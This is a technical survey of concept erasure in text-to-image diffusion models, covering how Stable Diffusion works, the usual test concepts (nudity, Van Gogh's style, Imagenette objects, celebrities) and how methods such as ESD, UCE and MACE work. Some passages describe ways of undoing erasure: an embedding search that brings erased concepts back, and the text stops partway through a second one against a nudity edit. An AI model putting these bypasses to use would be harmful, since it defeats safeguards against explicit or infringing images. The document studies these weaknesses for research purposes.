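# The Standard Test Concepts of Concept-Erasure Research and What They Leave Out

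## How text-to-image models work and what it means to erase a concept

Concept erasure is the practice of changing a trained text-to-image model, or the procedure that generates images from it, so that the model stops producing one chosen thing, called the target concept, but still produces everything else. The target concept may be nudity, a painter's style, or an object such as a dog. Research on concept erasure has grown quickly since 2023, following the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose code and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download. Much of this research still uses version 1.4 of that model, so it helps to understand its design first.

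### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and cleans it up over many small steps until an image remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this approach could produce high-quality images. In training, their procedure takes a real image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes in that step's share of random noise $\epsilon$:

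$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_1$ looks like the original and $x_{1000}$ looks like static. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts a small part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps; erasure experiments often use a faster sampler with 50. The network's predictions determine what kinds of image the model can produce, and the starting noise affects which one comes out. Most erasure work tries to change the predictions.

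Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore trained a separate network to compress images, ran the diffusion in the compressed space, and expanded the result with a decoder. Stable Diffusion follows this design. Its compressed image is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each.

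### From prompt to image

The prompt enters the model through a text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP as a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step uses 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusts the networks so that the vectors of true pairs move closer together and those of the roughly one billion false pairings move farther apart. The trained text encoder therefore gives a caption a vector close to those of the images it would suit.

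Stable Diffusion uses the text embedding, which consists of the encoder's output vectors for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Each vector also carries information from the tokens before it. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector of the marker that closes the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit that neutralizes only the vector of the target word can therefore leave enough information in the embedding for the model to draw the concept.

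Cross-attention carries the text embedding into the image. At each denoising step, every position in the compressed image supplies a query vector, and every token supplies a key vector and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

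The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each position matches each token. The softmax turns a position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted the weights in Imagen, a Google model, and found that at the pixels showing a bear, the weight was concentrated on the word "bear". They also found that scaling the weights for "fluffy" up or down in the prompt "a fluffy red ball" made the ball more or less fluffy.

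Many erasure methods edit the cross-attention layers, which seem a convenient place to remove a concept, but a concept can also reach the image by other routes. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar images of cars, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word. Self-attention, which exchanges information between positions in the image, contributed in both cases. Later models also have more text-processing components to edit. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to earlier Stable Diffusion versions with a second text encoder and a main network three times as large.

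The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's hold on the image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its conditioning information, by discarding that information at random. For a text-to-image model, the version without it can simply be an empty caption, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. At each step the sampler then obtains two noise predictions, one for the prompt $c$ and one for the empty caption $\varnothing$, and combines them:

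$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image and $s$ is the guidance scale. With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. With $s=1$ the prompt has the same influence as in training, and with $s>1$ it has more, which pushes the image further from what the model would produce without a prompt. This improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

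Bayes' rule explains why this works. The probability that an image $z$ has the label $c$ is proportional to $p(z\mid c)/p(z)$. The difference in the brackets estimates, up to a negative factor, the direction in which the logarithm of that ratio rises fastest. Because the sampler subtracts predicted noise, enlarging the difference moves the image toward one to which a classifier would assign a higher probability of "dog". Ho and Salimans caution that a network's estimates need not match any actual classifier. Reversing the sign pushes images away from "dog", and several erasure methods start from this.

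### Why remove a concept after training

Developers train these models on image-caption collections so large that, as *VisualErase* (2026) notes, they remain difficult to filter exhaustively. As a result, the models can reproduce explicit content, copyrighted styles and recognizable people. Gandikota and colleagues were responding to two worries, explicit images and the imitation of artists, and wrote while artists were suing the makers of Stable Diffusion.

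Prompt filters and image filters are simpler alternatives to erasure. A prompt filter refuses requests that contain listed words, but harmless words can also produce unwanted images. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traced exposed body parts in generated images to the words "rhodesian" and "birth". An image filter checks the finished image and blocks it if a classifier detects unwanted content. The first Stable Diffusion came with an image filter, but users had the code and could easily switch it off. Lu and colleagues accept that output filters are effective when people can reach a model only through a company's servers. The case for erasure is therefore strongest when users have the weights. Even then, it applies only to methods that edit the weights, because users can discard a modified sampling procedure as easily as a filter.

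Another remedy is to filter the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did this for version 2.0, using 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts, a set of user prompts that tend to produce objectionable images). A nudity detector flagged 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. In a similar test, Lu and colleagues counted 743 detections for version 1.4 and 586 for version 2.1. Retraining therefore reduced the nudity but left much of it in place, and some users complained that image quality had suffered. Retraining is also a very expensive way to fix a problem found after release.

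Concept erasure differs from machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as though particular training examples had never been in the data, for instance because a person has invoked a legal right to be forgotten. A model that has unlearned one photograph of a dog can still draw dogs, because it has seen many others. Erasing "dog" means removing something the model learned from a large share of its data, and no one can list the images responsible. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, adds that erasure assumes concepts are at least partly separable inside the model, so that one can be removed without removing others.

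### The three aims, with "dog" as the example

Suppose a developer wants to erase "dog". The request "a photo of the dog" should then produce a natural-looking image of something other than a dog. Cats, horses and airplanes should look as they did before, a property known as retention. Rewording the request, for example with "canine" or "pooch", should not produce a dog either. Lu and colleagues call these three aims efficacy, specificity and generality.

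In their test, they erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, one at a time. For "dog", the edited model generated 200 images from the word itself, 600 from the synonyms "canine", "pooch" and "hound", and 1,800 from the other nine classes, and CLIP classified them all. After erasure with their own method, CLIP recognized a dog in 11.1% of the "dog" images and 10.9% of the synonym images, and correctly identified 96.8% of the images from the other classes. With an earlier method, CLIP recognized a dog in 28.5% of the "dog" images but 44.5% of the synonym images, which suggests that the edit had partly targeted the word rather than the animal.

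To get a single score, Lu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three results, where $A_e$, $A_s$ and $A_g$ are CLIP's accuracy on the erased class, the other classes and the synonyms:

$$H = \frac{3}{(1-A_e)^{-1} + A_s^{-1} + (1-A_g)^{-1}}$$

The harmonic mean is low when a method fails on any one aim. One method in the comparison barely erased anything, and 97.6% of its "dog" images still showed dogs. It therefore preserved the other classes almost perfectly, at 98.1%, but its harmonic mean was only 3.9 out of 100. A plain average would have been about 35.

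Three synonyms substituted into a fixed sentence cover only a few of the ways to ask for a dog, so such a test is limited evidence that an erasure will withstand rewording. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025), which also uses the CIFAR-10 classes, nevertheless treats a low score on synonyms as a sign that rewording cannot easily defeat the erasure. Synonyms are also available only for some targets. Lu and colleagues tested them mainly on objects because synonyms for objects are more precise and more widely agreed on than those for celebrities and artists. For a target like violence, it is hard to say which words would count as synonyms.

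The check on retention has a similar weakness, since erasing "dog" is unlikely to do much damage to "truck" and does more to similar concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) shows a model failing on a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop after "cat" was erased. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), every method tested cut accuracy on "cup" to below 10%, but also cut accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50%. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks emphasize the strength of erasure and reveal little about whether similar but distinct concepts survive. "Dog" is also not an especially easy target, as *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that methods usually succeeded on proper nouns but had more trouble with common nouns, particularly "cat" and "dog".

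Removing a concept thoroughly also conflicts with preserving the model's other abilities. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which Gandikota co-wrote, reports a harder test on ten objects and three art styles. When prompted with the target's name, two variants of the 2023 method produced a recognizable target in 1.0% and 3.6% of images. When the researchers used an automated search to find an input embedding that would bring the target back, the figures rose to 31.8% and 65.9%. A more drastic method stayed at 0.6% under the same search, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 52%, compared with 70% and 71% for the two variants.

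The right balance between these aims depends on what a method's developer wants to remove, and the possible targets vary widely. The survey by Xie and colleagues counts the Eiffel Tower, the style of Van Gogh, violence and freedom as concepts. Experiments cover a much narrower range, with most papers testing on nudity, a few artists' styles and a few everyday objects. This raises the question of what methods become good at when researchers judge them on so few concepts.

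## Which concepts researchers test, and where they came from

The same few test concepts recur across erasure papers: nudity, the styles of named artists and a handful of everyday objects, joined later by celebrities and fictional characters. Most of them entered the field between late 2022 and 2024, in a few papers whose authors chose them for particular reasons. Later researchers have kept them, but often so they can compare their results with earlier ones.

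### A count of nineteen papers

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) lists the test concepts of nine papers that propose erasure methods and of ten earlier benchmarks. It sorts the concepts into five types and gives the number of each type that each paper tests. The table below shows how many papers test at least one concept of each type.

| Type of concept | Method papers (of 9) | Earlier benchmarks (of 10) | All papers (of 19) |
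|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Artists' styles | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Objects | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Celebrities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Copyrighted items | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The figure for styles is one too low because the list leaves out the four artists' styles that Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) erased in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The correct count is eight of the nine method papers. Each of the nineteen papers tests at least one of unsafe content, styles and objects, and nine test all three.

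Papers also usually test few concepts of each type. Wei and colleagues note that all but two of the method papers assess just 7 to 20 concepts. Five method papers from 2023 and 2024 each include a single category of unsafe content. The three most recent method papers include seven, which is also the number of categories in I2P.

The count is good evidence that the familiar types are common, but weaker evidence that researchers test nothing else. It covers nineteen papers, a small part of a fast-growing literature, and Wei and colleagues chose them as points of comparison for their own benchmark, not as a representative sample. The list's five columns also leave no place for other types of target, such as the eight memorized training images that Kumari and colleagues removed.

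### Nudity, one category of seven

The usual nudity test goes back to I2P, which began as a test of a much wider range of content. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) introduced I2P in *Safe Latent Diffusion* to measure how often Stable Diffusion produced images that might offend, insult or threaten people or otherwise cause anxiety. Using OpenAI's content policy for its DALL-E image generator as a reference, they chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

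They described these categories with 26 keywords and phrases and searched for each one on Lexica, a website that stores users' Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. They collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each search and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. An automated toxicity score flagged only 1.5% of these prompts, so a filter for offensive words would have caught very few.

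Their method was equally broad. At each denoising step, it steered the image away from a single text that listed twenty unwanted things, from "hate" and "theft" to "nudity" and "cruelty". To score the results, they combined two classifiers, NudeNet for exposed genitalia and Q16 for inappropriate content in general. With the unedited model, prompts in the sexual category produced inappropriate images 35% of the time, slightly below the 39% for all categories together, so by this measure sexual content was not the model's largest problem.

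Another experiment in the same paper shows why nudity attracted attention anyway. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The likely cause was the training data, since 90% of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" were explicit. The dataset's creators had labeled such images but left them in, and the developers of Stable Diffusion kept them too. An ordinary prompt could therefore produce pornography, and researchers could use a detector to count how often this happened.

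Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that inappropriateness varies between cultures and changes over time, and that their categories covered only images showing "tangible acts". This restriction leaves out any harm that has no visible act, such as publishing an innocent-looking picture of someone without their consent.

Gandikota and colleagues narrowed the test in 2023. They erased the single word "nudity", generated an image for every I2P prompt, and in their main results counted only exposed body parts. Their method reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Using every prompt made sense because many do not mention nudity, so they test whether the model still produces it without being asked. But this scoring misses violent images, such as a picture of a beating, unless they also show exposed body parts. Results for all seven categories appear only in an appendix,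 along with a version of the method that erases the whole twenty-item text.

Lu and colleagues then reused a nudity setting from another erasure paper. They erased four words ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") and ran all the I2P prompts, which cover seven kinds of harm, but again counted only body parts, so the benchmark was used to test only for nudity.

### From living artists to Van Gogh

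The second type of concept came from artists' complaints. In 2022, artists objected when an AI-generated picture won an art prize. Users of Stable Diffusion also found that prompts such as "art in the style of [artist]" could imitate particular artists, and in January 2023 several artists sued the model's makers. Gandikota and colleagues cited these events and chose targets that Stable Diffusion was already known to imitate: Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series "Ajin: Demi-Human".

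They also checked whether people found the imitations convincing. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist. After erasure, the average for images generated with the artist's name fell to 1.12. The study was small, but it supports the artists' complaint that the model had captured something recognizable about their work.

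Kumari and colleagues gave a more general reason. They believe every creator should have the right to opt out of large models, at any time and for any image, and retraining a model for each request would take far too much computation. They tested Greg Rutkowski and three artists who were long dead, Vincent van Gogh, Salvador Dalí and Claude Monet. Gandikota and colleagues had also used Van Gogh, but less prominently. They used his style to illustrate the difference between two variants of their method, and included him in an appendix with Warhol, Picasso, Rembrandt and Caravaggio.

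Van Gogh has since become the usual example. Three papers from 2026, discussed below, each erase his style and no other artist's. But he died in 1890 and his paintings are out of copyright, so removing his style protects no one and is useful only as a stand-in for removing the style of someone who has a complaint.

How well Van Gogh stands in for working illustrators depends on what the test measures. His fame makes the erasure task harder. After Kumari and colleagues erased "Van Gogh", the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and few working illustrators have titles that well known. But his fame also makes the test easier to run. *VisualErase* uses a classifier trained on WikiArt, a large collection of paintings, to decide whether his style has survived. A researcher who wants to erase a little-known illustrator's style may have no such classifier and may need to recruit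 human judges, as Gandikota and colleagues did.

### Objects, characters and celebrities

Gandikota and colleagues took their test objects from Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet image-recognition dataset with ten "easily identifiable" classes, including churches, parachutes, French horns, garbage trucks and tench, a fish. They chose objects to test whether their method could remove a whole class of things, not because anyone had complained about them, and presented the result as a sign of the method's versatility. The method worked unevenly. After erasure, a classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of the images that should have lacked one, compared with an average of 12.6% for the ten classes.

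Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, used the Imagenette classes again and suggested that erasure could be used to remove "harmful symbols and content". But their experiments removed things like French horns, not symbols. Even if a hateful symbol is as easy to recognize as a French horn, whether it is harmful can depend on where it appears, such as in a history book or on a campaign poster. Erasing a French horn does not test whether a method can tell such cases apart.

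Kumari and colleagues introduced characters as test concepts. They erased Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2 by teaching the model to draw a cat, a dog, a fish and a robot instead. Their concern was again the rights of creators. The same paper also tested eight memorized images, including a Captain Marvel poster. On average, 60.1% of the original model's images were near-copies of the memorized picture, and the edit cut this to 0.3%. Memorized images are arguably the clearest copyright problem, because the model reproduces a specific work and not just a style, but they have not become standard test concepts.

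Researchers began testing celebrities because of concerns about portrait rights and deepfakes. According to the list in *EMMA*, an earlier method called Forget-Me-Not had tested a few, but Lu and colleagues raised the number to 100. They began with 200 people whose Stable Diffusion portraits the GIPHY Celebrity Detector could identify more than 99% of the time. They erased half of these people and used the other half to measure retention. Wei and colleagues later drew 50 celebrities from the same detector's list, after discarding candidates whom Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably.

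This kind of selection has a sound technical basis. If the original model cannot draw someone, the person's absence from the edited model's images is not evidence that the erasure worked, and if no detector can recognize the face, researchers cannot score thousands of images automatically. But these requirements limit the tests to very famous people and exclude those with only a few photographs online, who have the same interest in controlling their likeness.

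### Why the set persists

Researchers still follow these early choices closely. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (February 2026) test nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, and say they chose the three groups "following previous work". *VisualErase*, from October, tests nudity, Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift, using the same GIPHY detector to identify her. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (November 2026) remove nudity and violence together and measure the effect on I2P. They also erase Van Gogh's style and five ImageNet objects. ImageNet's standard version has a thousand classes, yet all five objects (English springer, cassette player, church, parachute and tench) are among the ten that Gandikota and colleagues used in 2023.

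Researchers keep testing the same concepts mainly so that they can compare their methods with earlier ones. Reviewers and readers reasonably want to know whether a new method beats the old ones, and familiar concepts are the easiest way to show it. For Van Gogh, *AEGIS* compares its results only with earlier methods that had included him in their own evaluations. *VisualErase* relies on published code and ready-made edited models, which are not available for every type of concept, so the set of rival methods varies across its tables. Researchers who choose an unfamiliar target therefore have fewer results to compare with, unless they run the earlier methods themselves.

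Papers that test the same concept can still report numbers that aren't comparable. In the nudity test of Lu and colleagues, NudeNet detected 743 body parts in images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *HOSE*, it detected 560 in the same model's images on I2P. One difference is NudeNet's detection threshold, which was 0.6 in the first test and 0.7 in the second. Because a higher threshold gives fewer detections, a reader who compared the edited models' counts across the two papers could wrongly credit a lower count to a better erasure method.

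Researchers also tend to reuse the same model. All three papers from 2026 use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. *AEGIS* adds version 2.1 and cites thirteen earlier papers to support its choice of models, while *HOSE* explains that version 1.4 allows a fair comparison with existing methods. Version 1.4 also suits the standard concepts well, because it readily generates nudity and can imitate many artists. Lu and colleagues took their 200 artists from a database of those whose styles it can replicate.

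Researchers who moved to a newer model would have to check which of these concepts it can still generate and then repeat the earlier experiments on it. But staying with the older model means that many results describe a design newer models no longer use. For example, an edit that works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 has to be tested again on SDXL, because SDXL has a second text encoder.

### More names, but few new types

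One could object that the tests are not narrow. *Unified Concept Editing* erased up to 1,000 artists, and Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists and 100 celebrities. *EMMA* covers 206 concepts, made up of 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 brand logos and the seven categories of I2P.

Erasing many concepts is a harder test than erasing one, because edits can interfere with each other and with the concepts that should remain. Lu and colleagues give the example of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray. A method that erases Clinton can easily damage the model's concept of Murray, because they share a first name. Such collisions are common with 100 names to erase, and a test on a single celebrity would miss most of them.

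The results for 1,000 artists also show where one method broke down. *Unified Concept Editing* reports image quality as FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real photographs, so that lower is better. The original model scored 14.49:

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score (match between image and prompt, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
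| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

The model therefore remained usable after 100 erasures but not after 500. The result for 100 also depends on the setup. Each run used 1,000 artists, erasing some and explicitly protecting the rest from change, so the run with 100 erasures had 900 protected artists and the run with 1,000 had none. When Lu and colleagues applied the same method to 100 artists they chose, its FID was 77.72, compared with 12.71 for their own method. Having fewer protected artists may explain the poor result, since they saw a similar decline when the first method erased more than ten celebrities and protected only 100 others.

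These experiments show how many erasures a model can tolerate, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of target. Every artist is the same kind of target, a name that the prompt either contains or does not, with a typical look and "art" as an obvious replacement. Success with a thousand such names gives no reason to expect success with violence, which has no single look, or with harm that depends on who is doing what to whom. *EMMA* tests more concepts of each type, with more demanding prompts than usual, but the types are still the familiar ones.

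The range of targets is growing mainly in unsafe content. The three most recent method papers that *EMMA* lists cover seven unsafe categories instead of one, and *HOSE* erases violence as well as nudity. Violence was already one of the seven categories Schramowski and colleagues set out in 2022, so these papers are returning to a range the field had at the start.

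## What counts as a concept for an erasure method

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely, and Xie and colleagues define it as a meaningful unit that a model can generate. An erasure method is more restrictive because its formula takes particular inputs, such as a word, a pair of prompts or a marked region of an image, and it cannot target a harm that does not fit those inputs.

The best-known methods date from 2022 to 2024, but researchers still use them. For example, the experiments in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) include three of the methods below: ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE.

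### Pushing the model away from a word

Gandikota and colleagues called their first method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It aims to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the target concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original weights, $\theta$ is the edited weights, and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model implies a 90% chance that one image shows a dog and a 1% chance that another does. Erasing "dog" with $\eta=1$ makes the first image 90 times less likely relative to the second.

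Bayes' rule turns this into a formula for noise predictions, by the same reasoning that explains classifier-free guidance. For the prompt $c$, the edited model should predict

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change that the word makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this change, whereas ESD subtracts a multiple of it. With $\eta=1$, the new prediction is as far from the prediction without a prompt as the old one was, but in the opposite direction.

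The developer supplies only the word "dog". Training uses two copies of the model, one of them frozen. At each of 1,000 steps, the trainable copy partly denoises an image for the prompt "dog". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions. Training adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction matches the combined one.

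ESD therefore needs a text that stands for the concept, and the difference in the bracket must contain the concept and little else. It does not need a substitute, because the formula specifies only what to move away from. The drawback is that, as *All but One* (2023) notes, ESD tends to replace the target with something unrelated. When Lu and colleagues used it to erase celebrities, fewer of the resulting images contained a face at all. *CRCE* (2025) adds that ESD does not account for which other concepts are related to the target.

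Gandikota and colleagues also found that different concepts need different edits. Their ESD-x variant, which they recommend for artists' styles, changes only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the prompt. ESD-u, which they recommend for nudity and objects, changes the other layers and affects images whatever the prompt says. When they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' styles lost some of their features too. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still describes ESD-x as the variant for styles and ESD-u as the one for nudity.

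### Giving the model something else to draw

Kumari and colleagues started from the question of what the model should draw instead. In their method, Ablating Concepts, the user supplies an anchor concept that is broader than the target or similar to it, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. The researchers then replace "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. During training, they add noise to a cat image and compare the model's predictions for the two versions of its prompt:

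$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t)\big] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|\Big]$$

The anchor prompt is $a$, the target prompt is $c$, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the anchor's prediction fixed during training, so only the target's prediction changes. Since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", the researchers also train on ordinary cat images with their correct prompts, which protects the anchor. Even so, *All but One* reports that this loss also affects nearby concepts.

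The user's choice of anchor determines what counts as a successful erasure. "Cat" is an obvious anchor for "Grumpy Cat", as is "painting" for "Van Gogh painting". The method provides no way to choose an anchor when the user cannot think of a suitable one.

Gandikota and colleagues made the replacement much faster in Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which needs no training and takes less than a minute. It changes only the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values for cross-attention. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices and $W$ its edited version. Each concept to erase, in a set $E$, has an embedding $c_i$ and a desired output $v_i^*$. This output is what the old matrix produces for the replacement, so $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, where $c_i^*$ is the replacement's embedding. A second set, $P$, contains concepts to preserve, with embeddings $c_j$. UCE looks for the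 $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

The first sum is small when each erased concept produces its replacement's output, and the second when each preserved concept produces the same output as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j\in P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j\in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

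The superscript $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so a product such as $v_i^*c_i^{\top}$ is a matrix that links an input to an output. The first bracket collects the desired links, and the inverse of the second corrects for overlap among the inputs.

The replacement can be "art" for an artist, and UCE uses the empty prompt for nudity. In both cases, the method treats the concept as a vector and must change that vector's output without disturbing others. If an artist who is not in $P$ has an embedding equal to 0.8 times the target's, plus a part that the edit leaves alone, that artist's output shifts by 0.8 times as much as the target's. One matrix multiplies every token's vector separately, so it is also hard to target a combination of harmless words without changing what each word does.

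### Finding the concept in the picture

MACE, by Lu and colleagues, combines a UCE-style edit with a search for the concept in the image. To remove the traces that a target leaves in the surrounding words of the prompt, the edit maps those words' keys and values to the ones they would have if the prompt named something harmless. It doesn't change the target word itself.

The second stage deals with the target word. The original model generates eight images of the target, and Grounded-SAM, a tool that finds objects from a text description, marks the region that shows it. Training then reduces the attention that this region gives to the target's tokens:

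$$\min \sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\big\|A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\big\|_F^2$$

$S$ is the set of the target's tokens, and $A^i_{t,l}$ is the map of attention weights for token $i$ at denoising step $t$ and layer $l$. The mask $M$ marks the region, $\odot$ multiplies the map and mask position by position, and the squared norm sums the squares of the products. Each target gets its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and a final closed-form step merges the adapters into the model.

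Lu and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that a concept appears in an image only if it strongly influences several patches. This is plausible for a face or a dog, and their results support it for faces. After they erased 100 celebrities with the first stage alone, a detector still recognized 67.8% of them, compared with 96.5% for the original model. With the full method, it recognized 4.3%, and its accuracy on the celebrities they wanted to keep fell only slightly, from 85.1% after the first stage to 84.6%.

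MACE also needs harmless substitutes for the concepts it erases. Lu and colleagues used "a person" for groups of celebrities and "a person wearing clothes" for nudity. They found no suitable broader categories for the ten CIFAR-10 objects, so they picked scenes at random, which paired "dog" with "sky" and "cat" with "forest". The erasures still worked well, so a substitute does not have to resemble the target. But a user who asks for a dog and gets a picture of the sky may think the model is broken.

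### Steering while the image forms

Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights alone and changes the sampling procedure. Alongside the user's prompt $p$, Schramowski and colleagues give the model a text $S$ that lists unwanted things, and subtract a correction $\gamma$ at each denoising step:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

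The factor $s_g$ is the usual guidance scale. The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the compressed image. It is zero unless comparing the predictions for the prompt and the unwanted text suggests that the prompt is leading toward the unwanted content. Images from harmless prompts should therefore change little. The correction starts only after a warm-up period, so that the overall composition can form first. A momentum term strengthens the correction when successive steps push in the same direction.

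Like ESD, this method needs a text and a direction. It needs no anchor, because the rest of the user's prompt determines what the image shows. It also allows the most flexibility in what counts as unwanted. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements, and they offer four strength settings. An operator can edit the list or change the setting for each user, which is impossible once an erasure is in the weights.

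Sampling-time methods are also easier to carry over to new models. *SAFREE* (2024) presents a training-free filter for unsafe concepts. The filter cut unsafe outputs by 48% on SDXL and by 47% on Stable Diffusion 3, whose main network has a different design. The paper also applies the filter to two video models.

### Four assumptions about a concept

These methods rest on four assumptions:

1. The concept has a name, and the embedding of that name captures it.
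2. It has a harmless substitute.
3. It is separable from other concepts, as a direction in the model's numbers or as a region of the image.
4. It is unwanted wherever it appears.

| Method | What names the concept | Substitute | How it separates the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | A word or phrase | None | Direction in the noise predictions |
| Ablating Concepts | Prompts that contain the name | Anchor chosen by the user | Difference between two prompts |
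| UCE | Embedding of the name | Another concept or the empty prompt | Vector in the text embedding |
| MACE | A phrase | Broader category or random scene | Region of the image |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | A list of unwanted things | None | Direction in the noise predictions |

The evidence on names is mixed. In favor of the assumption, Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", without using its name. Prompts with the name produced the tower in 79 of 100 images before these erasures and in 38 on average afterward. Erasing the descriptions clearly affected prompts with the name too, though about half of the towers remained.

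Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, provide evidence against it. After a UCE edit, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated images. They then looked for a different embedding $c'$ that the edited matrices would treat as the original matrices had treated $c$, the embedding of "nudity":

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\big\|W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\|^2$$

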